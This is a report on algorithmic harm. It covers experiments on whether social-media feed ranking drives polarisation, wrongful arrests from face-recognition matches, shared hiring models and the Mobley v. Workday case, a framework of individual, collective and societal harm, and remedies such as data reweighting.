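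Critics argue that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory with 100,000 automated accounts. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, but the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in ideology as the accounts followed them. However, a growing share came from conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. Because the accounts were automated, the study could not show which recommendations people would choose to watch.

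### What the ranking promotes

An earlier paper, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, links hostile political posts to higher engagement on two of the largest platforms but cautions that this is only a correlation. Users might simply follow angry people. Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for the same person, so they could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom that person chose to follow.

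Users rated the ranked tweets 0.47 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones, and 0.75 angrier when only political tweets were compared. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24. After reading them, users felt slightly worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The language model GPT-4 rated the text of the same tweets and gave similar results, so the pattern probably doesn't come from the readers' own politics.

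In 2023, X's ranking promoted popular posts as well as angry ones. Posts in the ranked feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feeds. In the ranked feeds, posts by political activists were 27% more common and posts by entertainment accounts 22% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

In a recent experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, researchers wrote the ranking rules themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes how they assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. Engagement ranking amplified moralised, emotional and toxic political posts, according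 to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). The third feed reduced this amplification without making people enjoy the platform less. Because the pattern appeared on another platform, with a ranker built by outsiders, it is unlikely to be specific to Twitter's code.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Hostile or one-sided posts matter less if they don't change the people who see them. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on several experiments with consenting users, and it could not block publication of the results.

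Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter-bubble theory by moving posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 users for three months around the election. The change reduced like-minded sources from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. It increased sources on the other side only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because politically mixed sources filled much of the gap.

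The experiment did not detectably change any of the eight main measures of attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. It was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. People also responded more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they missed some of what the researchers had hidden.

Guess's team replaced the whole ranking with a chronological feed. People spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a George Washington University institute. Affective polarisation again did not change significantly. Another experiment, which removed reshared posts, also found no effect on attitudes, according to a Niskanen Center interview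 with Guess.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and his co-authors did not report these changes, so readers could not have known about this weakness in the study. The study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of all news views fell by about 24% after election day.

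For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. Undoing the 24% drop would raise that to about 78, so the ranked feed would have 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently, and it overcorrects because the drop covered only a little more than half of the experiment. Facebook's ordinary ranking may still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the study reported.

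The criticism also weakens the finding on polarisation. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer, the study compared a chronological feed with a ranked feed that was milder than usual. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment is less open to this objection, because both of its groups used Facebook's ranked feed.

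### A copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube instead of asking YouTube for access. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the last video, while for others three did. The rest took the other side. People watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes.

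The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted recommendations than with balanced ones, about the difference random clicking would have produced. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the only significant shifts in opinion were 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The fourth experiment assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage, which also produced no substantial change in attitudes.

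The opening video did influence moderates, sometimes by two or three times the smallest effect the experiments could reliably detect, so the survey questions could pick up persuasion when it occurred. But 23 minutes of video is a poor test of what years of viewing might do, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group.

### Two experiments on X

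In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the tone of people's feeds without trying to change the feeds' political balance. They built a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed, used a language model to score each political post for eight traits, such as hatred of opponents and support for political violence, and reordered the posts before the user saw them. Posts with at least four of the traits counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

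The researchers assigned 727 people to an experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 to one that added them. In each experiment, some people kept their normal feed for comparison. After a week, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by a similar amount.

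That makes a small change sound large, and the estimates are imprecise. The true effect of removing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two experiments found effects of nearly equal size in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if neither effect were real. Three-quarters of the participants said that the extension had not affected their experience, which leaves few who could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Nobody measured how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

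To test X's own ranking algorithm, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in 2023 to spend seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three-quarters had previously used the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows, in percentage points, how users who switched differed from those who kept their old setting.

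| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, unlike any of the effects of switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people who try the ranked feed start following activists it has shown them, and keep seeing those activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. If that's right, the Meta experiments could have found no effect from switching the ranking off even if the ranking had changed people's views years earlier.

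Another possible explanation is that people who used the chronological feed before the study had deliberately turned off the default, so they may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond to political posts. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't adjust for traits like independence of mind.

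Affective polarisation did not change. X's ranking shifted users towards conservative positions, rather than pushing each side towards its own extreme as the filter-bubble theory would predict. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. If Democrats stayed where they were, the parties would have moved further apart on policy, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

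### Why the results differ

The Meta studies found no effect on affective polarisation after three months, while Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week. What each team changed in the feed explains this difference better than the length of the experiments does. Nyhan and colleagues removed posts by source, whatever they were about, which cut uncivil posts by only about 1.2 a day. Piccardi and colleagues moved a mean of 85 hostile posts a day down each feed (median 22). The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but not by enough to account for such a gap. The results suggest that seeing contempt for opponents polarises people more than seeing agreement among friends does.

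The platforms differ too. Politics made up about 7% of a typical Facebook feed in 2020 and 32% of the feeds in Piccardi and colleagues' study, which excluded people who saw little of it. When feeds are mostly family photographs, an experiment has less political content to change. X may also be unusual, since Gauthier and colleagues found that its ranking favoured one party, which another company's ranking might not do.

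Seven weeks of X's ranking changed views on current events but not party loyalty or affective polarisation. This may be because many people have felt the same way about the two parties for decades, while few had a settled opinion on a criminal investigation that was still in the news.

A newer test suggests that changing how feeds are ranked has a real but very small average effect on polarisation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a competition to design better rankings. Its organisers tested the five winners on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Across 9,386 people, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their experiment could detect a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 among its participants, so imprecision is unlikely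 to explain why they found none. The newer test changed feeds in different ways, on more platforms and during a different election, any of which could explain the difference in results.

Sceptics think such numbers support their case. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates how much algorithms are responsible for exposure to harmful content and how much social media causes polarisation. The experiments support them on the direct effect of a changed feed over weeks or months.

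But every one of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If politicians and journalists learn that insults spread further and so write more of them, people with a chronological feed will read those insults too, because they follow the same politicians. If both groups in the experiment become equally more polarised as a result, the researchers will report no effect. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about both the Meta studies and their own. Experiments that change one user's feed at a time cannot show whether the problem is large or negligible.

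Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether remove the posts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation. Because participants gave up everything on Facebook, including its users and their arguments, the result can't show how much the ranking contributed.

Researchers also have trouble knowing what they are testing. Companies change their rankings without notice, as Meta did in 2020, and seldom give outside researchers access. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a New York University research centre, describes this lack of access as a major obstacle. Researchers who use browser extensions like Piccardi and colleagues' don't need a platform's permission, but they can't choose from all of its posts.

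### Flawed data or a chosen goal

Bias in a news feed can come from how the feed weights users' reactions as well as from flawed data. Flawed data is the cause often cited for feeds, along with Amazon's recruiting tool and Google Photos, and feed data is flawed because clicks depend partly on which posts earlier rankings showed and in which position. But even a feed that predicted every user's clicks, replies and reactions perfectly would put a furious political post above a holiday photograph if its weights favoured strong reactions. With those weights, more data, or data from a more representative group of users, would make the feed better at finding posts that provoke people.

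The health algorithm that predicted spending is a closer parallel, because it too accurately predicted the wrong thing. The researchers who studied it changed the outcome by changing the label it was trained to predict. Milli and colleagues similarly ranked the roughly 20 tweets they had for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's top ten.

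Feeds that gave people what they asked for were also closer to a filter bubble. They were less partisan mostly because they dropped tweets by the user's opponents, and less hostile mostly because they dropped attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feeds were drawn from only 20 tweets, half of them picked for engagement, which may have included few polite ones from opponents. A real platform with more tweets to choose from might do better, but a feed that gave people exactly what they asked for might still be narrower as well as calmer.

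When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this narrowing. That rule adds the designer's goal to the user's own wishes. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) takes the idea further by building measures of anti-democratic attitudes into the ranking formula. Somebody has to decide which attitudes count as anti-democratic, and not all users and politicians will accept the decision.

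Today's feeds suffer from measurement bias if the company wants to show people what they value, because engagement is a poor proxy for that. Surveys can improve the measure. Facebook, for example, reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction after surveys showed that users disliked seeing it on their posts. If the company instead wants attention to sell to advertisers, engagement measures that well, and the objection is to the goal.

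The two goals may conflict less than companies fear. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing most hostile posts did not significantly reduce visits, time spent, likes or reposts. People reposted 0.46% of what they saw instead of 0.74%, but in a study of that size the difference could easily be chance. A company with hundreds of millions of users could test whether the drop was real, and would lose money if it were.

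## Harm to individuals, groups and society

People harmed by a biased system often can't measure their loss the way a company can measure what it loses by changing its feed, and some never learn that a system affected them. Others have spent months in jail and can document every day of it. Any list of known victims is therefore likely to miss the less visible harms, including small harms to many people across a country.

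### Three levels of harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) classifies the harms of AI by whose interests they set back. It defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which includes the breach of a right as well as physical injury.

Individual harm damages the interests of an identifiable person, such as a Black man arrested after a false face match. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers with only skin colour in common. Societal harm damages an interest that the whole society shares. On this view, a white person who is never misidentified still has an interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

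Many setbacks are not harms in this sense because they are not wrongful. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate, for example, has not been wronged. Unequal results can be evidence of harm, but showing harm also requires an argument that the system treated people wrongly.

At each level, people can be harmed by losing an opportunity or by being demeaned. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, called the first "allocative" harm and the second "representational" harm in her 2017 lecture *The Trouble with Bias*. When Google Photos labelled Jacky Alciné and his friend as gorillas, the label was degrading, though he lost no job or money. A woman whom Amazon's tool ranked low could have lost a chance of a job without anybody insulting her. A wrongful arrest causes both kinds of harm, since it takes away a person's freedom and marks them as a criminal.

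The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. An employer can reconsider a rejected applicant, but Google couldn't withdraw an insult that Alciné had already seen. A demeaning label can hurt many people who were never in the photograph, while a lost job usually affects one applicant and their family.

### Why victims seldom go to court

Much of the law relies on injured people to complain. Smuha describes three obstacles to such complaints, which she calls the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems.

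People often don't know that a system harmed them, or can't prove it. A rejected job applicant doesn't see their score or how the same résumé would have done under another name. Regulators can have the same difficulty. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias in a police algorithm more than a year after police chiefs did.

The threshold problem is that a harm can be too small to be worth pursuing. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a London Sainsbury's ordered a shopper, Warren Rajah, to leave after a face-recognition alert about somebody else. He had to send the system's supplier, Facewatch, his passport and a photograph to prove that he was not on its list. The supermarket apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. At a B&M shop in Cardiff, staff wrongly accused Byron Long of stealing £75 worth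 of goods on a visit when he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. He refused a £25 voucher, and a campaign group complained to the regulator for him. Few people would pay a lawyer over such an incident. If 10,000 shoppers each suffered a loss worth £100 and a claim cost £500 to bring, the losses would total £1 million, but no shopper would have a financial reason to sue.

The egocentrism problem arises when people give up their own protection for something they want, such as a free social-media account. They can consent only for themselves, but a company can use what it learns from them to target others who never agreed. If that targeting damages an election, it also affects people who don't use the platform.

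The table applies the three levels to the cases in this report. "Shown" means there is direct evidence of the harm, and "inferred" means the harm is a plausible consequence of something researchers or journalists have documented.

| Case | Individual harm | Collective harm | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Inferred: no identified woman lost a job | Inferred: the tool marked down some women's résumés, with unknown effects on hiring | Inferred: less equal access to work |
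| Google Photos and face recognition | Shown: a degrading label and arrests of innocent people | Partly shown: tests found more false matches for some groups, but how many arrests this caused is unknown | Inferred: less equal treatment by police |
| News feeds | Shown but small: angrier posts, and political posts users wanted less | Inferred: more hostility towards the groups that such posts attack | Inferred: lasting polarisation |

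Harm from face recognition is the best documented, partly because arrests leave records. Police write down why they arrested somebody, a court keeps the file, and the suspect may be able to prove they were elsewhere. An unsuccessful job application leaves much less evidence, so the table does not reliably show which system did the most damage.

### Arrests after false matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. Face recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a poor-quality image of a man stealing watches from a shop. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to forbid arrests based on a face match alone.

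In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. Police had searched for the face of a woman who had returned the victim's phone to a petrol station, and the victim then chose Woodruff's photograph from a line-up. A federal judge later ruled for the police without a trial.

By June 2026, more than a dozen such arrests were known in the United States, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

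Dillon, the Florida man, was accused of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told police he had been more than 300 miles away. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant left out much of what he knew. The search image was poor, and Dillon's distinctive features differed from the suspect's. A database of number-plate sightings indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around that date. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, but Dillon lived across the state in Fort Myers. If the complaint is right, police already had the evidence that should have cleared him.

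Other lawsuits make similar claims. Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota allegedly treated a match as enough for an arrest (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same mistake in Florida. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's security system matched him to a man the casino had banned. The city's liability depends on how it trained its officers, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

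Most of the known American victims are not white, although Lipps and Killinger are. This fits the higher false match rates that many tests have found for darker-skinned people, but a dozen or so cases can't show how much of the pattern comes from the software. A group might make up 15% of the population but 30% of the people police search for. Because the software usually mistakes a person for someone else in the same group, about 30% of false matches would then be to members of that group, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone.

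### The Kentucky ruling

In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that detective Ryan Kilmer ran an image from the bank's camera through face-recognition software, which matched it to two different men. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. The lawsuit doesn't explain why Kilmer chose him over the other man. According to the lawsuit, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair.

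Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right.

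The ruling makes it harder for a detective to argue that nobody knew a match was insufficient, but it is one trial judge's decision early in a case. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Osorio has not yet proved his account.

The arrest happened even though, according to the complaint, the Florence police already treated matches only as leads. A template policy for Kentucky police forces from the state's League of Cities, KLC (2025), similarly states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of evidence that American police need for an arrest. The judge saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. A rule that matches are only leads has little effect if the officer can leave a match's weaknesses out of a warrant application.

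### The algorithm's error and the officer's

A wrongful arrest of this kind happens only when the software returns the wrong person and the police miss the mistake. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for people in each of two groups, none of whom are in the database. The software wrongly returns somebody in 1% of searches for the first group and 5% for the second, or 100 and 500 false matches. If officers miss one error in ten, they arrest 10 innocent people from the first group and 50 from the second.

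If officers missed only one error in a hundred, these figures would fall to 1 and 5. This would protect far more people in the second group, but their risk would still be five times as high. If the software instead had a 1% error rate for both groups and officers checked as carelessly as before, there would be 10 wrongful arrests in each group. Better checking would prevent more wrongful arrests overall, but only the better software would remove the inequality.

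The calculation assumes that officers catch mistakes equally often in both groups and that they judge matches independently of the software. The second assumption is doubtful. Software that searches millions of photographs returns the people who look most like the suspect, so an officer checking a wrong match is comparing the suspect with an unusually close lookalike. A witness who sees that person's photograph in a line-up has the same problem. The identifications of Williams and Woodruff therefore added less evidence than they appeared to. Number-plate records, phone locations and bank records are better checks because they don't depend on what anyone looks like.

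Bot Mutiny reports that the British police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators made too few other enquiries before acting on a match. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. The figure does not show how many returned the right person.

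CaraComp also reports that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, a suspect can't find out that the investigation began with a face match, and an inspector can't count how often such matches were wrong. In 2024 police in London stopped Shaun Thompson after cameras that scan passers-by misidentified him, and in 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a false match for a burglary in a city he had never visited. There are likely other British victims, since some searches were not recorded.

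According to Bot Mutiny, police forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The people in those photographs could be falsely matched in any later search. More accurate software would reduce that risk, but it would still leave people in the database who should not be there.

Companies have their own reasons for separating human errors from technical ones. In both shop cases, Facewatch blamed staff. That seems right for Rajah, since Sainsbury's admitted the alert was about another customer. If staff had wrongly recorded Long as a thief, the fault would lie in the label attached to his face, and even a perfect match would have led them to the wrong man. Smuha describes the general difficulty as one of "many hands", in which the developer, the organisation using the system and its staff each contribute to a harm, and no single one is clearly responsible.

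### One model, many employers

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less if all the employers use the same model. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for the same job at ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The table compares ten independent judgements with one shared model that gives every employer the same answer.

| Outcome | Ten independent judgements | One shared model |
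|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| People no employer wrongly rejects | 1,074 | 8,000 |
| People all ten wrongly reject | 0.001 | 2,000 |

The average error rate is the same in both columns, so an accuracy test of each employer's system would show no difference. But the chance that all ten employers reject a given applicant is 20% if they share a model, and about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) if they judge independently. If just two of the ten made their own decisions, the number of applicants rejected by all ten would fall from 2,000 to 80.

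In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when the same rule excludes somebody from a broad range of opportunities. In their view, a single employer that rejects people for an arbitrary reason, such as an odd file format, may be foolish but usually commits no special moral wrong. They suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that the same people don't lose every time. An employer would probably object to rejecting a higher-scoring candidate at random, but would lose little by it when the candidates' scores are nearly equal.

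A hiring model shared by several employers can shut out people who belong to no legally protected group, such as those with an unusual job title or a career gap. Suppose the model is also biased and wrongly rejects 30% of women and 20% of men. If three employers judged applicants independently at those rates, all three would wrongly reject 2.7% of women and 0.8% of men. If they shared one model, the figures would be 30% and 20%. The ratio between women and men would fall from 3.4 to 1.5, but the number of extra women shut out would rise from 19 per 1,000 to 100 per 1,000.

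Employers can also lose from sharing a model. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that each employer may do better by adopting a more accurate algorithm, but all may hire weaker candidates once everyone has adopted it. In a small version of their argument, two employers, in random order, hire one person each from three candidates worth 3, 2 and 1. A manager ranks the candidates correctly 57% of the time and randomly the rest of the time. An algorithm ranks them correctly 60% of the time and randomly the rest.

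If both employers rely on their own managers, their average hire is worth 2.305. If only one switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 2.329. If both switch, the average falls to 2.300, because the second employer repeats any mistake in the ranking that the first one used. If one then switched back, its average would drop to 2.297. The differences are tiny, and an algorithm that was much better than the managers would still raise the average. The example shows only that improving each employer's accuracy doesn't guarantee better hiring overall.

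Real employers were never fully independent, since they see the same qualifications and share many prejudices. In *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues therefore divide the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected by chance. If three systems each wrongly reject 20% of people, all three would reject 0.8% by chance. If all three actually reject 4%, the measure is 5. In their experiments, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models that developers had adapted from the same large pretrained model.

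Employers who use the same chatbot might reject different people, because their instructions and company descriptions differ, and such details changed the models' decisions in the hiring experiments described earlier. Nobody has published the data needed to measure how often one commercial model rejects the same applicant across many real employers.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit in California may reveal some of that data. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

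American employment law mainly covers employers, and Workday argued that it did not make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated applicant screening to its software. She let the disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period in question.

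Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. A hundred rejections are weak evidence by themselves. If an applicant has an independent 3% chance of success with each employer, the chance of 100 rejections in 100 applications is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Among thousands of people who apply that often, hundreds could be rejected every time without any bias or shared model. Mobley's lawyers need to show that the software lowered the chances of people in a protected group, and customers can set it up differently.

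The collective action addresses two of the obstacles Smuha describes. Many applicants can share the cost of a claim that one could not afford alone, and a court can order a company to disclose records that a rejected applicant would otherwise never see. It remains a remedy for collective harm, because only members of the affected group can join.

### Is societal harm more than the sum?

Smuha argues that some harms would remain even after a court had compensated every individual victim. This claim can be tested against policing in South Wales, where officers used a smartphone app in 2025 to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers chose to scan, but about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). They were about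 4.2 times as likely as white people to be scanned relative to population, and about 2.6 times as likely relative to arrests.

Neither comparison shows whether the scans were fair. Population figures don't account for any differences in who was reasonably suspected, and arrest figures may reflect the same unequal policing they are meant to test. The total is also small, with about 65 people from ethnic minorities. The force said the figures raised concerns. The disparity arose from officers' choices before the software compared any faces, so an algorithm with no errors would not remove it.

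If some of those scans were wrongful, then on Smuha's account they harmed the people scanned, together harmed ethnic minorities, and also damaged everyone's interest in equal treatment. A sceptic can ask who holds that last interest. If each resident holds it, the damage is a sum of small individual harms with many more victims. If society holds it separately, Smuha needs to explain how a society can lose something that none of its members loses. Her wording allows both readings, since she writes of an interest that individuals "share" and of one "held by society at large".

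This objection is hard to answer with the policing case. If police wrongly scan 100 people in each of two towns, choosing them at random in one and only from a minority in the other, the second town seems worse. But the sceptic can attribute the difference to individual harms that a count of scans leaves out. The scans in the second town also demean the people scanned, and other members of the minority may avoid the town centre or hesitate to call the police. The comparison shows that the sum of individual harms is difficult to calculate, which is a weaker conclusion than Smuha's.

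Polarisation and political manipulation are better examples of harm to society that can't be measured by adding up individual losses. Suppose a million people vote and one side is ahead by 504,000 to 496,000. A manipulative campaign persuades 5,000 of the leading side's voters to switch, and the other side wins by 501,000 to 499,000. The 5,000 may be content with their new opinions, and none of them could prove much of a loss in court. The harm comes from the combined effect of their votes, which changed the government even though no single switch would have, so it is misleading to divide that harm among the voters.

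The sceptic can still reply that individuals bear the harm, because supporters of the losing side were denied a fair contest and everyone has to live under the resulting laws. Newspapers and politicians also change votes all the time, and persuasion counts as a harm in Smuha's sense only if something about it was wrong, such as deception.

Societal harm from feeds is a reasonable concern, but the direct evidence is weak, and the experiments described in the previous section do not establish it. Smuha expects such harms to build up slowly over many repeated uses, which would explain why short experiments miss them. This would also make a false claim of harm difficult to disprove.

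Smuha's argument about the law is stronger than her claim about what societal harm is. Even if every societal harm consists of many small individual ones, courts seldom add up losses that millions of people have not noticed. Environmental law faced a similar problem, because a factory can pollute a river without harming any one resident enough to justify a lawsuit. European lawmakers responded by requiring assessments before a project starts, funding an agency to monitor the environment, and letting people challenge certain decisions without proving that they were harmed. Smuha proposes similar measures for AI. The independent watchdog for police technology that the Home Office announced in November 2026 resembles the first two measures, since it could act before any victim comes forward.

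The South Wales figures became public through a similar right when the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't require the person asking to have been scanned. Smuha wants such a right to cover the AI systems that public authorities use, including those they buy from private companies. It would not cover a private employer's screening software, so rejected applicants would still depend on lawsuits like Mobley's to find out how the software evaluated them.

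## Correcting the data and where that falls short

Lawsuits such as Mobley's begin after people have been harmed, but developers can act earlier by correcting the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. A correction can work well if it matches the flaw. Balancing the data between groups is the most common advice, but in experiments it has reduced bias less than its popularity suggests.

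### Matching the remedy to the flaw

| Remedy | Flaw it can correct | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting more examples | Too few examples of a group | Prejudice in how people label them |
| Reweighting existing examples | A small group's weak influence on training | Wrong labels, and too little variety within the group |
| Changing the label | A proxy that fits some groups badly | Scarce examples, and any faults in the new label |
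| Adjusting thresholds or outputs | Unequal rates of errors or positive answers | What the model has learned |

Changing the label requires a better measure, which a developer may not have. Researchers studying the health algorithm could count chronic conditions because the hospital recorded them for all its patients. But an employer that wants to replace "was hired" with "did the job well" has no performance records for the people it turned away.

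Adjusting the outputs is often the easiest remedy. An employer could compare women only with women and interview the top 10% of each sex. If past managers marked all women down by about the same amount, this would undo the penalty, because the penalty would not change how women rank against each other. But the software would need to know each applicant's sex, and since 1991 American law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

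*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder adjustment. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", so the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model still associated prompts like "CEO" with white men.

### What reweighting changes

Consider again the invented collection of 95,000 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 5,000 of darker-skinned people. If L₁ and L₂ are the average losses on the two groups, ordinary training minimises

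0.95L₁ + 0.05L₂

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each picture in the smaller group by 19, which gives the groups equal influence. Training then minimises

0.5L₁ + 0.5L₂

The model change considered earlier lowered the loss by 0.01 on each lighter-skinned face and raised it by 0.1 on each darker-skinned one. It lowers the value of the first formula by 0.0045, so ordinary training tends to make the change, but it raises the value of the second by 0.045, so reweighted training tends to avoid it. However, counting each of the 5,000 pictures of darker-skinned faces 19 times adds no new faces, and a large model may memorise the existing ones.

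Reweighting doesn't help when the labels are wrong. In the invented hiring records, the company hired 10% of 8,000 men and 5% of 2,000 women. Suppose the women were just as able, so that 10% of them should have been hired too. A model that can recognise women's résumés from proxies gives them the score s that minimises

w × [100(1 − s)² + 1,900s²]

where w is the weight on each woman's record. The weight multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't move the minimum, which is at 100/2,000, or 5%, for any w.

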